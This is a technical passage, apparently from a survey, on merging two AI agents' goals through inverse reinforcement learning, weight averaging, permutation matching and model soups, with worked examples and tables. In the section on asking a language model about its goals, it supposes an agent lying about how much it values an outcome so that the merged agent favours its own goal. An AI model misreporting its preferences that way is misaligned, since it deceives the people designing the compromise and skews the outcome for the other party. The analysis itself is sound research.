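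*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for agents trained with a bonus for unpredictable behaviour, perfect knowledge of behaviour in one environment determines the reward up to shaping of this kind and changes to rewards that the agent has no chance of receiving. The ambiguity from shaping can still be large, because it leaves one free number per situation. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that, whatever value we choose for each situation, some reward function produces those values together with the observed policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that observing the same kind of agent in two sufficiently different environments, or with two different discounts, removes this freedom and determines the reward up to an added constant.

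### Why a little randomness is only a partial cure

An agent with a KL penalty gives small probabilities to options it likes less, and in real models these probabilities carry information. Shi and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter language model to give better answers and another to give safer ones, then combined the two with a *negative* priority for safety. As the priorities for better and safer answers went from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9. The safer copy had evidently learned which answers to avoid, and its probabilities were good enough for the combined model to favour those answers. This shows that the small probabilities roughly indicate which answers an agent likes less, but a compromise may need them to be accurate.

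Kurennoy and colleagues prove that near-optimal training doesn't make them accurate enough. Their proof uses the earlier three-option example, in which a mistake in training had swapped each agent's two small probabilities (1% for the third option and one in a million for the other agent's favourite). But the same probabilities could also be correct, and the right compromise would then be very different. Take $\beta = 0.1$ and an even reference:

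- If training was perfect, each agent rates the third option 0.46 below its own favourite and the other agent's favourite 1.38 below. Averaged over the agents, the third option beats either favourite by 0.23, so the merged agent should usually choose it.
- If each agent has its two small probabilities the wrong way round, the third option is worse than either favourite by 1.15 on average. The merged agent should then almost never choose it.

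Even a developer who knows both agents are within 0.01 of optimal can't rule out either possibility, because each agent loses less than that from the mistake. The safest policy is to choose the third option about 13% of the time. This loses about 0.12 whichever possibility is true, roughly 13 times what either agent lost from the mistake.

This gets worse as the small probabilities shrink. If each agent chooses the third option once in a million runs, and the other's favourite once in $10^{18}$, each agent loses only about three millionths from the mistake, while the safest merged policy loses about 0.49. By shrinking the probabilities further, Kurennoy and colleagues prove that requiring the agents to be close to optimal, however close, does not limit the merged agent's loss. The result holds even for merging rules that randomise, sample from the agents any number of times, or are given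 a bound on the agents' errors.

The construction needs ever larger gaps between the rewards, and the largest gap is 1.4 in the first case and 4.1 in the second. If the rewards, the reference and $\beta$ all stay within fixed limits, every option keeps some minimum probability and the loss can't grow without limit.

Shi and colleagues prove a guarantee that seems to say the opposite. Let $L$ be the largest error in the logarithm of any option's probability, for either agent. Let $C$ be a limit on how far the agents' actual and ideal policies are from the reference, measured as the KL divergence from the reference to each of them. Then the product policy's loss, in units of $\beta$, is at most

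$$2\,e^{C} L.$$

The two theorems are compatible because they use different measures of the agents' errors. Kurennoy and colleagues measure an error by how much the agent itself loses from it, so an error about an option it chooses 1% of the time adds little to their measure. $L$ is the largest error on any option, however rarely the agent chooses it. In the three-option example, $L$ is 9.2 and the guarantee allows a loss of up to 286, but the product policy's actual loss is 0.97.

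In the corridor with a KL penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, $C$ is about 3. If every probability were within about 1% of its ideal value, the product would lose at most about 0.04. This guarantee is useful, but it requires the same accuracy even for the probability that A goes right, which A almost never does. With $\beta = 0.05$, the same accuracy only guarantees a loss below about 1, which is more than the door is worth.

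Shi and colleagues expect $C$ to be small in practice, because developers limit how far a model moves from its reference and often stop training early. This is plausible for lightly adapted chatbots but much less so for agents that pursue their goals single-mindedly, since they have to move far from any reference that doesn't already share their goal.

### What else there is to look at

Many agents learn action values as well as a policy, and A's value for the door could be 0.8 even if A never goes through it. At the start of the corridor, averaging the two agents' exact values gives 0.5 for left, 0.5 for right and 0.8 for the door, so the door has the highest average. In some other problems, however, averaged values are too optimistic.

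Skalse and colleagues give a general argument for looking at such values. If one thing can be computed from another, it can't reveal more about the reward than the other does. An optimal policy can be computed from exact action values, so the values reveal at least as much as the policy. But a trained agent has only estimates of these values. If A settled on going left early in training, it may have tried the door only a few times and never corrected its early estimate of that action's value.

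We could also put A in situations it doesn't normally meet. If we block the left end, A goes through the door, which shows that it prefers the door to nothing. To measure how strongly, we could offer a risky route that reaches the left end with a known probability and otherwise ends the run with nothing. A takes the door when that probability is below 0.8 and the risky route when it is above. Each test can halve the range of possible values, so ten tests can locate the door's value to within about one part in a thousand.

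*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a result of this kind for an observer who can place an agent in any environment. The number of environments needed to find a reward over $d$ situations to within an error $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. For observers with a limited choice of environments and few demonstrations, the paper gives a method that picks a nearly optimal set of tests. It treats differences between reward functions as superficial if no test could reveal them, and ignores them. That is reasonable for predicting a single agent, but one of those differences is the scale of the reward, which a merger of two agents has to take into account.

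Tests like these also assume that A pursues its goal competently in unfamiliar situations. In Ortner's red and blue rooms, an agent can be optimal in the long run and still behave badly in a room it soon leaves for good. If A wanders when we block the left end, it may be indifferent to the door, or it may never have learned what to do.

We can ask a language model about its goals. Asking it to rank the outcomes isn't enough, because A ranks left above the door and the door above right whether the door is worth 0.8 or 0.2 to it. We also have to ask it to compare lotteries over the outcomes. But an agent that knows how its answers will be used may have a reason to lie. Suppose that A's priority is 0.51 and B's is 0.49. If both answer honestly, the merged agent uses the door and A gets 0.8. If A claims that the door is worth only 0.1 to it, the door's score falls to 0.44 and going left scores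 0.51, so the merged agent goes left, which gives A 1 and B 0.

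## Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks

Averaging the weights of two networks with the same design generally does not produce behaviour halfway between theirs, because behaviour does not change in proportion to the weights. A signal passes through many layers, and each layer multiplies it by that layer's weights. The output therefore depends on products of weights, and the average of two products is generally not the product of the averages. Per-step mixing failed in the corridor for the same reason, except that the products there were of probabilities.

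### Two identical agents that cancel out

A *neuron* multiplies each input by a weight and passes on the sum. Many networks use a rule called relu, under which a neuron passes on 0 if the sum is negative, so relu(3) is 3 and relu(−3) is 0.

A network with one input $x$ and two such neurons can compute relu($x$) − relu(−$x$). This equals $x$ for every input, because the first neuron is nonzero only for positive inputs and the second only for negative ones. A second network has the same two neurons stored in the opposite order.

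| | First neuron, input weight | First neuron, output weight | Second neuron, input weight | Second neuron, output weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Network 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged network outputs 0 for every input. If $x$ is a robot's distance from its target and the output is the robot's speed towards that target, both original networks bring the robot to the target, but the averaged network leaves it standing still. The original networks behave identically in every situation, so this failure does not require conflicting goals.

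Mixing in less of the second network still shrinks the output. If the second network contributes a share $\lambda$ of each weight, the merged network outputs $(1-2\lambda)^2 x$, which is $0.36x$ at a share of one fifth. The factor is squared because the signal passes through two layers of weights, each of which shrinks it to 60% at that share. Ten such layers would leave less than 1% of the signal.

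### A running robot

In a real network the mismatch is messier, but the result can look similar. Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, tested weight averaging on a simulated cheetah-like robot that receives reward for running forward and a penalty for effort. They used two scripted teachers. Teacher A gave forward progress a share of 0.6 and the effort penalty 0.4, and teacher B reversed these shares. They trained policies in pairs, one for each teacher, using a reward function estimated from that teacher's choices between short clips of movement. Both policies in a pair started from the same random weights. They then blended the trained networks in five proportions and scored every blend by both teachers' true goals.

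| Share of B's network | Teacher A's return | Teacher B's return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2332.0 | 1485.3 |
| 0.4 | 1029.0 | 635.9 |
| 0.5 | 819.6 | 497.8 |
| 0.6 | 896.4 | 546.2 |
| 0.8 | 2428.1 | 1547.7 |

As B's share grows, both returns fall until about the midpoint and then rise. In a compromise, A's return should fall throughout while B's rises. The figures are averages over five pairs of policies, and the differences between pairs are much too small to explain the dip (the standard deviation of A's return is 549 at a share of 0.2 and 65 at the midpoint).

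Each teacher's return is a known weighted sum of the robot's total forward reward and total effort penalty, so we can also calculate those two totals from the returns. At a share of 0.2, the forward reward is about 4,025 and the effort penalty about 208. At the midpoint, they are about 1,463 and 146. The half-and-half robot therefore has only 36% of the forward reward but 70% of the effort penalty of the robot at 0.2. That is a worse result even for the teacher who cares more about saving effort.

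Neither the table nor the text of the paper gives the returns of the two unmixed policies, so we can't tell how much the first fifth of blending had already reduced returns. The closest available comparison is a welfare score that counts the worse-off teacher's return twice as heavily as the other's. *LEMUR*'s own method, which trains a set of policies on weighted sums of the estimated rewards, scored 4,886. The same formula applied to the midpoint returns gives about 605. The comparison favors *LEMUR*, since its figure comes from the best run in the set and the midpoint returns are averages, but this is unlikely to account for an eightfold gap. A single agent trained on the plain average of the two estimated rewards also did poorly in the paper's main experiments, which complicates the case against weight averaging.

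### Loss barriers

Researchers measure this kind of damage with the *loss barrier*. A network's *loss* is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If $L$ is the loss, and $\Theta_A$ and $\Theta_B$ are the two networks' complete lists of weights, the barrier is

$$\max_{0\le\lambda\le 1} L\bigl((1-\lambda)\Theta_A+\lambda\Theta_B\bigr)-\tfrac12\bigl(L(\Theta_A)+L(\Theta_B)\bigr).$$

The barrier between two networks is the loss of their worst blend minus the average loss of the two originals. When the barrier is close to zero and the originals perform about equally well, the networks are *linearly connected*. In the swapped-neuron example, the loss is the squared error in reproducing $x$, averaged over $x = 1$ and $x = -1$. Both originals have a loss of 0. The blend's loss is 0.41 when one network's share is one fifth, and it peaks at 1 at the midpoint, so the barrier is 1.

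Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone point out in their tutorial *Model Merging* that independently trained networks are usually not linearly connected. It helps if the two networks share the early part of their training. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes how to find out how much they have to share by copying a partly trained network, finishing the two copies' training separately with different random noise, and measuring the barrier between them. In one of its experiments, the barrier disappeared for copies made after about five passes through the training data. Adikari and colleagues' policies shared their starting weights but separated at the very beginning of training, so the dip in their returns fits this pattern. The researchers' own explanation is that weight averaging seems to rely on models that stay in one linearly connected region,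 as fine-tuned versions of a single model may.

### Putting the neurons in the same order

Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change what a network does, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match. The random starting weights determine which neuron learns which job, so two networks may have learned the same jobs but stored them in different places. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of possible orders at about $10^{3498}$ for a simple network with three layers of 512 neurons, compared with at most about $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

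Their work builds on a 2021 conjecture by Rahim Entezari and colleagues about networks trained with *stochastic gradient descent*, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on small random batches of data. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) states the conjecture informally: for two such networks, there is with high probability a way to reorder the neurons of one that makes the barrier between them sufficiently small. If that is right, most of the barrier between separately trained networks comes from the order of their neurons rather than from differences in what they have learned.

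Ainsworth and colleagues give three ways to look for the right order:

- *Activation matching* runs both networks on the same data and pairs up neurons that respond to the same examples.
- *Weight matching* needs no data. It looks for the order that makes the two lists of weights as similar as possible.
- The third method uses the training data to search directly for an order that gives the halfway network a low loss. It works best but takes far more computation.

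In the swapped-neuron example, weight matching multiplies each weight in network 1 by its counterpart in network 2 and adds up the results. The total is −4 in the stored order and 4 if we swap network 2's neurons. After the swap, the two networks have identical weights, so their average outputs $x$, as each network does.

Larger networks are harder because reordering one layer changes the best order for the next. Finding the best combination of orders is NP-hard, so no known fast method is guaranteed to find it. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore improve the order of one layer at a time until nothing changes, which usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes.

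All three methods removed the barrier between networks that recognise handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, weight matching removed it for a common type of image network, the ResNet, but only when the layers were much wider than usual. On ImageNet, a larger and more varied set of photographs, matching cut the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues also couldn't find a good order early in training, and they constructed networks between which no order removes the barrier. Neither result contradicts the conjecture, because the search may have missed the right order among so many possible ones, and ordinary training did not produce the constructed networks.

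Extra width plausibly helps because a neuron is more likely to have a close match when there are more candidates. Even a close match is inexact, however, so averaging the two neurons' signals reduces the variance. If the signals are equally strong and have a correlation of 0.6, their average has only 80% of their variance, and such losses can build up from layer to layer. *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks* (2026) credits Keller Jordan and colleagues with showing that this variance collapse can remain after matching and with proposing a repair that rescales the merged network's signals.

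In the experiments with partly trained copies, a reordering that connected two finished networks also connected other networks that had branched off from the same two training runs. This suggests that matching finds more than an arrangement that happens, by chance, to work for one pair of networks.

### What transformers add

Most language models today are *transformers*, and for them reordering neurons isn't enough. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes other changes to the weights that leave the behaviour the same. Some parts of a transformer use two sets of weights only through their product. With single numbers, the pair 2 and 3 has the same effect as 6 and 1, because both products are 6. But averaging the two pairs gives 4 and 2, whose product is 8. All the layers also read from and write to a shared list of numbers, which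 one can rotate like the axes of a graph as long as every layer uses the rotated version.

Researchers trained small transformers from scratch, several on photographs and two on text. They used different kinds of matching to align the networks, then measured the barriers between them, meaning how much the loss rises when two networks' weights are blended. Learned matching adjusts the transformations that align the networks so that the blended network has a lower loss.

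| Method | Barrier, photographs (CIFAR-10) | Barrier, text (small GPT-2) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.69 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching with reordering only | 0.45 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotations | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learning the matching took 5 passes through the photographs, compared with 150 for the original training, so it takes much less computation than training a new network.

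Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, applied learned matching to published models already trained at full scale, and transformed both networks instead of only one. For two versions of Pythia, a billion-parameter language model, the barrier was 4.60 with plain averaging, 4.75 with weight matching and 0.23 with their method. The barrier is measured in loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A barrier of 4.60 therefore means that the worst blend typically gives the right token about a hundredth of the probability that the originals do. With a barrier of 0.23, it gives about four fifths. Weight matching alone did slightly worse than plain averaging here, although on simpler networks it had been nearly as good as the most computationally demanding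 method.

The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters, so size doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. The barrier was significantly higher for OLMo, a model of about the same size. Li and Shen take this as a sign that training data, starting weights and the course of training matter too.

Learned matching needs a loss to minimise. The choice is obvious in these experiments because Pythia's two versions have the same task, but not when agents have different goals. To match A's network with B's, an engineer would have to decide what counts as a good blend, and the natural measure is a weighted sum of the two parties' losses. Anyone who has that sum can train an agent on it directly. Weight matching avoids this problem because it doesn't use the loss, but it barely helped with large transformers.

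### Networks that use different cues

All these methods assume that the two networks do essentially the same things inside. That may be false even when they give the same answers. Suppose that a set of photographs shows cats and dogs. A shape cue $s$ is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Each photograph also has two marks in the background, $t$ and $u$, each equal to 1 or −1, which happen to be equal in every photograph of a cat and different in every photograph of a dog. One network looks at the shape and another looks at the marks:

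$$\text{relu}(s)+\text{relu}(s)-1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{relu}(t+u)+\text{relu}(-t-u)-1.$$

Both networks output 1 for every cat in the set and −1 for every dog. A weighted average that gives the second network a weight of one third still outputs −1 for dogs, but only 1/3 for cats. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the barrier in squared error is about 0.22. Reordering the neurons doesn't lower it, since the first network's two neurons are identical and neither responds to the marks, so the barrier here comes from a difference in what the networks have learned.

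*Mechanistic mode connectivity* is the study of whether networks with different internal mechanisms are connected. Ainsworth and colleagues cite two relevant findings. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2021 that independently trained networks learn meaningfully different features in some cases. Juneja and colleagues showed in 2022 that even fine-tuned networks are not always linearly connected, so a shared starting point does not guarantee a linear connection.

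A's and B's networks would probably differ more than two classifiers that learned the same task. A's network has to track where the left end is, and may have no neurons that respond to the right end at all. Li and Shen say that models trained with substantially different objectives remain challenging for their method. They also limit it mainly to models with compatible designs and dimensions, which two AIs from different organisations may not have.

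Soro, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LS-MERGE*, propose a way round the second limit. They train another network to compress each model's weights into a code of a standard size, then average the codes and expand the result back into weights. They found that the codes for Gemma and Llama, two families of language model, occupied separate regions until a further step aligned them. Their tests measure the merged model's knowledge and reasoning, but not whose goals it pursues.

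### Competent, but not yet a compromise

An experiment in *Git Re-Basin* comes close to merging two slightly different goals. Ainsworth and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, between two networks. The first received 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80% of those from the other 50, and the second received the rest. After weight matching, the averaged network had a lower loss across all 100 categories than either original, but not a higher accuracy. It still did worse than a network trained on all the data, which corresponds to an agent trained on the sum of both goals.

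Even a perfect match between the networks would not guarantee a compromise. Suppose the barrier is zero by both parties' standards, so that the merged network serves each of them at least as well as the two originals do on average. In the corridor, A gets 1 from its own network and 0 from B's, so the merged network must give A at least 0.5, and the same holds for B. But each would also get 0.5 on average from a fair coin toss between the original networks, and 0.8 from the door.

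Whether the merged network does better than the coin toss depends on what the originals' scores contain. In the most favourable case, the two networks share every weight except those in the last layer. The raw scores are then linear in the weights that differ, so averaging the weights averages the scores exactly, and the result is the product policy with equal priorities. With the corridor as a single choice, the first row below is the earlier pair of agents trained with a KL penalty, and the second row is a new pair:

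| Raw scores for left, right and door | A | B | Average | How often the merged agent uses the door |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to the agent's utilities | 10, 0, 8 | 0, 10, 8 | 5, 5, 8 | 91% |
| High only for the agent's favourite | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0 | 5, 5, 0 | 0.3% |

The second merged agent gives each party only about 0.50. In both pairs, A usually goes left, B usually goes right, and the weights are perfectly aligned. Merging fails for the second pair because its scores contain no information about the door being worth 0.8 to each agent, and reordering or rotating the weights cannot add it.

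## Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned versions of one model

Averaging two networks that start from the same trained model avoids most of the problems of averaging separately trained networks. The two networks' neurons start in the same order and have the same functions. They still match after further training on each agent's goal (*fine-tuning*) if that training changes the weights only a little. This is the most favorable case for averaging agents instead of goals, and it often works.

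### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proposed this procedure for a model that has to serve several goals:

- Start from a pre-trained model that already does the task reasonably well.
- Make one copy for each goal, and fine-tune each copy on that goal's reward alone.
- Average the copies' weights, giving each copy a share.
- Choose the shares by testing several blends on held-out examples, or simply set each copy's share equal to its goal's priority.

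Weight averaging is attractive because, like multi-objective decoding, it needs only two training runs for two goals. The standard method, which trains on the weighted sum of the rewards, needs a new run for every set of priorities. When Rame and colleagues averaged results over all the priorities a user might have, the standard method needed many more than two runs to match weight averaging with two.

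The method rests on two hypotheses. The first is that each party's reward from a blended network is at least the weighted average of its rewards from the original networks, so no party does worse than under a one-off lottery with the same shares. The second, stronger hypothesis is that the blends form the whole Pareto frontier. In the corridor, a network that tossed a coin once to choose left or right would satisfy the first hypothesis, but only a network that used the door would be on the frontier between those two options.

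Most of the language experiments used LLaMA, a model with 7 billion parameters. For news summaries, one copy learned to write complete summaries and another learned to write factually accurate ones. The blends did better than the lottery on both rewards, and so did the blends in the other tasks. The true frontier is unknown in problems like these, so Rame and colleagues compared the soups with networks trained on weighted sums of the rewards. They measured the area between each method's results and an ideal point, so a lower figure is better. (The figures are comparable only within a row.)

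| Task | Soups | Training on weighted sums |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of news stories | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |
| Image captions | 0.140 | 0.140 |

The soups were about 8% worse on news, 1% better on Reddit posts and equal on captions. The caption rewards were two automatic measures of how closely a caption matches human-written ones. So the claim that soups are close to Pareto-optimal means that they do about as well as the standard method with the same starting model and training set-up. Matching the standard method is less impressive where that method does badly. In one task, a network had to locate objects in photographs, with separate rewards for small, medium and large objects. Training on all three rewards together left its performance about where it started, and averaging the three specialists only brought back the starting performance.

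Rame and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to walk, using one reward for speed alone and another that also penalized effort. This is much the same trade-off as for the cheetah, whose returns collapsed at the midpoint. Here, every blend of the two policies' weights beat the lottery, although a robot trained on the average of the two rewards did slightly better than the soup. The cheetah's policies shared only random starting weights, whereas a soup's copies start from the same pre-trained network. Rame and colleagues say that their hypotheses depend on this shared pre-training.

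### Why a soup can beat training on the sum

In a few experiments, the soups did better than networks trained on the weighted sum of the rewards. In one of these, a 2.2-billion-parameter model generated images, and two reward models scored them for beauty. A soup with a 10% or 20% share of the second network scored higher on the first reward than the network trained on that reward.

No method can beat the true maximum of a weighted sum on that same sum, so the networks that the soup outscored can't have reached their maximum. Rame and colleagues speculate that averaging weights also cancels out some of the noise of training. Each run drifts in a partly random direction, and averaging the weights reduces that drift. This would explain why the soup sometimes scores higher when training is imperfect, but it doesn't show that averaging weights is a better definition of a compromise. Averaging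 several networks trained on the same weighted sum should also remove noise.

The gains were largest when the two rewards were similar. For captions, soups clearly beat training on the sum for one pair of closely related measures, but did worse for a pair that included the measure that conflicted most with the others.

### Small changes are nearly linear

A network's output is a complicated function of its weights, but a short enough stretch of any smooth curve is nearly straight. Let $f(\theta)$ be the raw score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to some response, and let $\bar\theta$ be the average of A's weights $\theta_A$ and B's weights $\theta_B$. If the two sets of weights are close together,

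$$f(\theta_A) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_A-\bar\theta), \qquad f(\theta_B) \approx f(\bar\theta) + \nabla f(\bar\theta)\cdot(\theta_B-\bar\theta),$$

where $\nabla f$ lists how fast the score changes with each weight. A's weights differ from the average by exactly as much as B's do, in the opposite direction. When we average the two scores, these terms cancel, and the result is approximately $f(\bar\theta)$. So averaging the weights is approximately the same as averaging the raw scores, and this gives the product policy, applied at each token.

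The error grows with the square of the distance between the networks. Suppose a network's score is the product of its two weights. If both weights are 1.1 in A and 0.9 in B, the scores are 1.21 and 0.81, which average 1.01. The averaged network's weights are both 1, so it scores 1, and the error is 0.01. If the weights are ten times further apart, with both at 2 in A and 0 in B, the scores average 2 but the averaged network still scores 1. The error is then 1, which is a hundred times larger.

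When two models differ only in a linear last layer, averaging their weights gives exactly the product policy, however far apart their policies are. If the policies are very close, the arithmetic and geometric averages are nearly the same. For example, if A gives an option a probability of 0.10 and B gives it 0.12, the arithmetic average is 0.11 and the geometric average is about 0.1095 before rescaling. The kind of average makes a large difference only when the agents want clearly different things.

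Rame and colleagues tested the approximation on image captions by averaging the two networks' predictions instead of their weights. Averaging predictions gave similar but somewhat better results, as we would expect if averaging weights is a slightly inaccurate way of doing the same thing. Averaging weights has the advantage that the user runs one network instead of two.

Averaging the weights of two fine-tuned copies of one model can therefore come close to adding their goals, under the same training conditions as for the product policy. The averaged model also has the product policy's weaknesses, including the trouble with the passage and the two rooms.

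### Two goals with different priorities among the weights

We can also look at the rewards directly as functions of the weights. Near its best point, a smooth reward looks like the top of a hill, and a quadratic formula describes it well. Rame and colleagues use this to work out when a soup is optimal. In the simplest version, each party's reward falls by a constant times the squared distance from its own best weights. If that constant, the *curvature*, is $\eta_A$ for A and $\eta_B$ for B, the weights that maximise the sum with A's priority $p$ are

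$$\hat\theta = \frac{p\,\eta_A\,\theta_A + (1-p)\,\eta_B\,\theta_B}{p\,\eta_A + (1-p)\,\eta_B}.$$

This point always lies on the line between the two networks. With equal curvatures and equal priorities, it is the midpoint, so plain averaging gives the true compromise.

With unequal curvatures, the best point is still on the line, but the best shares differ from the priorities. For example, if the best value for a single weight is 0 for A and 1 for B, and B's reward falls four times as fast, the best value at equal priorities is 0.8. A then loses 0.64 and B loses 0.16, an average of 0.4. At the midpoint, A loses 0.25 and B loses 1, an average of 0.625. An engineer can find the better point by trying several blends and measuring both rewards, but not from the two weight files alone, because the weights do not contain the curvatures.

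The best point can leave the line altogether if the parties care about different weights. Suppose that A's best weights are (0, 0) and B's are (1, 1). A's reward has a curvature of 9 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and B's has 1 for the first and 9 for the second. Their losses at the point $(x, y)$ are

$$9x^2 + y^2 \quad\text{for A}, \qquad (x-1)^2 + 9(y-1)^2 \quad\text{for B}.$$

When A and B have equal priority, the best point is (0.1, 0.9). The first weight stays near A's preferred value because it matters most to A, and the second stays near B's.

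| Network | A's loss | B's loss |
|---|---|---|
| A's own, at (0, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| B's own, at (1, 1) | 10 | 0 |
| One-off lottery, fair coin | 5 | 5 |
| Midpoint, at (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best joint network, at (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.9 |

No other blend helps. To bring A's loss down to 0.9, the soup would have to sit at (0.3, 0.3), where B loses 4.9.

The midpoint is twice as good as the lottery for both parties, and every point on the line meets the lottery condition. But each party still loses almost three times as much as necessary at the midpoint, so again the absence of a barrier does not guarantee a compromise.

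Rame and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of shortfall when each weight contributes separately to the loss, as it does here. Let $\Delta$ be what each party would lose by using the other's network (10 in the example). With equal priorities, the limit depends on the largest ratio between the parties' curvatures for any one weight.

| Largest ratio of curvatures | Most that the best blend can lose compared with the joint optimum |
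|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8% of $\Delta$ |
| 9 | 16% of $\Delta$ |
| 100 | 24% of $\Delta$ |

The example's shortfall is 2.5 − 0.9 = 1.6, or 16% of 10, which is the largest possible for its ratio of 9. The shortfall stays below a quarter of $\Delta$ however large the ratio becomes, but this is reassuring only when the weights are close enough together that each reward looks like a single hill.

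The remedy is to average each weight with its own shares, in proportion to how much each party's reward depends on it. In the example, A would get 90% of the first weight and 10% of the second, and the result would be exactly (0.1, 0.9). Rame and colleagues point to an earlier merging method that estimates these sensitivities, but they consider the estimates hard to obtain for networks with billions of weights. The engineer would also have to run each network on suitable data. This method does more than average two files, because it also uses information about how each party's goal depends on the weights.

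### Networks whose best compromise is off the line

The quadratic example assumes a convenient shape for the rewards. Shi and colleagues prove that with real neural networks and a KL penalty, the best joint network need not be on the line either. Their proof uses three options, three agents that each want a different one, and $\beta = 1$. Each agent's network gives a raw score of 1 to that agent's favourite option and 0 to the other two, using a neuron that the other networks don't use.

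The problem appears with just two of these agents. The score passes through two layers of weights, and at each layer averaging halves the contribution of a neuron that only one of the networks uses. The merged network therefore gives each agent's favourite option a score of 1/4, whereas training on the averaged rewards would produce a score of 1/2. The merged agent chooses each favourite 36% of the time, compared with 38% for an agent trained on the averaged rewards, and chooses the option that neither agent wants 28% of the time, compared with 23%. Averaging the networks in unequal shares would not help, because it would favour one of the agents.

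The loss here is only about 0.006 in the penalised score. The effect is larger for agents that pursue their goals more strongly. In the corridor example with $\beta = 0.1$, agent A's scores for left, right and the door were 10, 0 and 8, and agent B's were 0, 10 and 8. If the two networks use separate neurons in the same way, the merged scores are 2.5, 2.5 and 4 instead of 5, 5 and 8. The merged agent then goes through the door 69% of the time instead of 91%, as if the developers had trained it with twice the penalty.

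Shi and colleagues proved that such networks exist, not that fine-tuning usually produces them. Two copies of one pre-trained model are more likely to share their neurons than the networks in the proof. But the theorem still rules out a general guarantee for soups, even with the KL penalty, which makes multiplying whole-response policies exact. Shi and colleagues add that even if the best network is on the line between the two models, the relation between the priorities and the best shares can be complicated, so using the priorities as the shares may give a poor result.

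They also show how to make a soup fail deliberately. An *attention* layer in a transformer determines which earlier words matter by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Reversing the sign of the weights that produce both leaves the product unchanged. But if only one of two nearly identical networks has these signs reversed, the weights average to almost 0, and the merged layer loses most of its ability to tell words apart.

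Shi and colleagues tested weight averaging on two language models, one fine-tuned for relevance and one for factual accuracy. Averaging did about as well as multi-objective decoding, which combines the models' scores. They then reversed the signs in the last two layers of one model, which does not change its behaviour, and averaging did noticeably worse than multi-objective decoding.

Ordinary fine-tuning would not flip these signs, so this isn't a problem for a developer who trains both copies. But if two parties do not trust each other, one could hand over a network that behaves exactly as promised but spoils the average. A method that works with policies would be unaffected, since it uses only each network's behavior.

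### What a soup gave three objectives

The most detailed numbers on soups and competing goals come from Shi and colleagues' test with the three Llama 2 models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. At equal priorities, the average reward was 0.39 for the soup and 0.44, or 12.8% higher, for multi-objective decoding. We can use the original models' rewards to add the one-off lottery and the three unmerged models to the comparison.

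| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for helpfulness | 1.91 | −1.15 | −0.44 | 0.11 |
| Trained for harmlessness | −0.83 | 1.62 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Trained for humour | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |
| Lottery among the three | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Multi-objective decoding | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

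The soup does better than the lottery on helpfulness but worse on harmlessness and humour, so the lottery condition fails for two of the three goals. The soup's average across the three goals is about the same as the lottery's. The differences are small and come from a single set of trained models, but they do not support the idea that a soup achieves most of what a joint agent could.

When the goals have equal priority, the model trained only for humour has a higher average reward than either merged model. Shi and colleagues report ten sets of priorities in which every goal has a nonzero priority, and in all ten, one of the three unmerged models has a higher weighted reward than both decoding and the soup. Decoding beats the soup in seven of these sets. The soup beats decoding in the other three, all of which give helpfulness a priority of at least 0.4.

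By the strict definition, neither merged model is a compromise between these rewards, because a model with a higher weighted sum was already available. This comparison may understate the merged models' performance, since the table omits the training penalty for leaving the reference policy. A merged model probably stays closer to the reference, so its penalty would be smaller. The parties may also prefer the decoding method's results because none of its three rewards is negative, which the weighted sum does not reflect. As with the divided dollar, adding up the rewards can favour a one-sided result.

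### Merging many times during training

A soup averages the copies once, after training. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) average the copies every $m$ steps, replace each copy with the average, and continue training each one on its own goal.

If $m$ is 1, this is the same as adding the goals. Both copies start a step from the same weights $\theta$. Training moves each a small distance $\eta$ along the slope of its own loss, $g_A$ or $g_B$, and the average of the results is

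$$\tfrac12(\theta - \eta g_A) + \tfrac12(\theta - \eta g_B) = \theta - \eta\,\tfrac12(g_A+g_B),$$

which is exactly the step that a network trained on the average loss would take. If $m$ is the full length of training, the method is an ordinary soup. Adding the goals and averaging the agents are therefore two ends of one scale, and the setting in between is how far the copies may drift apart before they merge.

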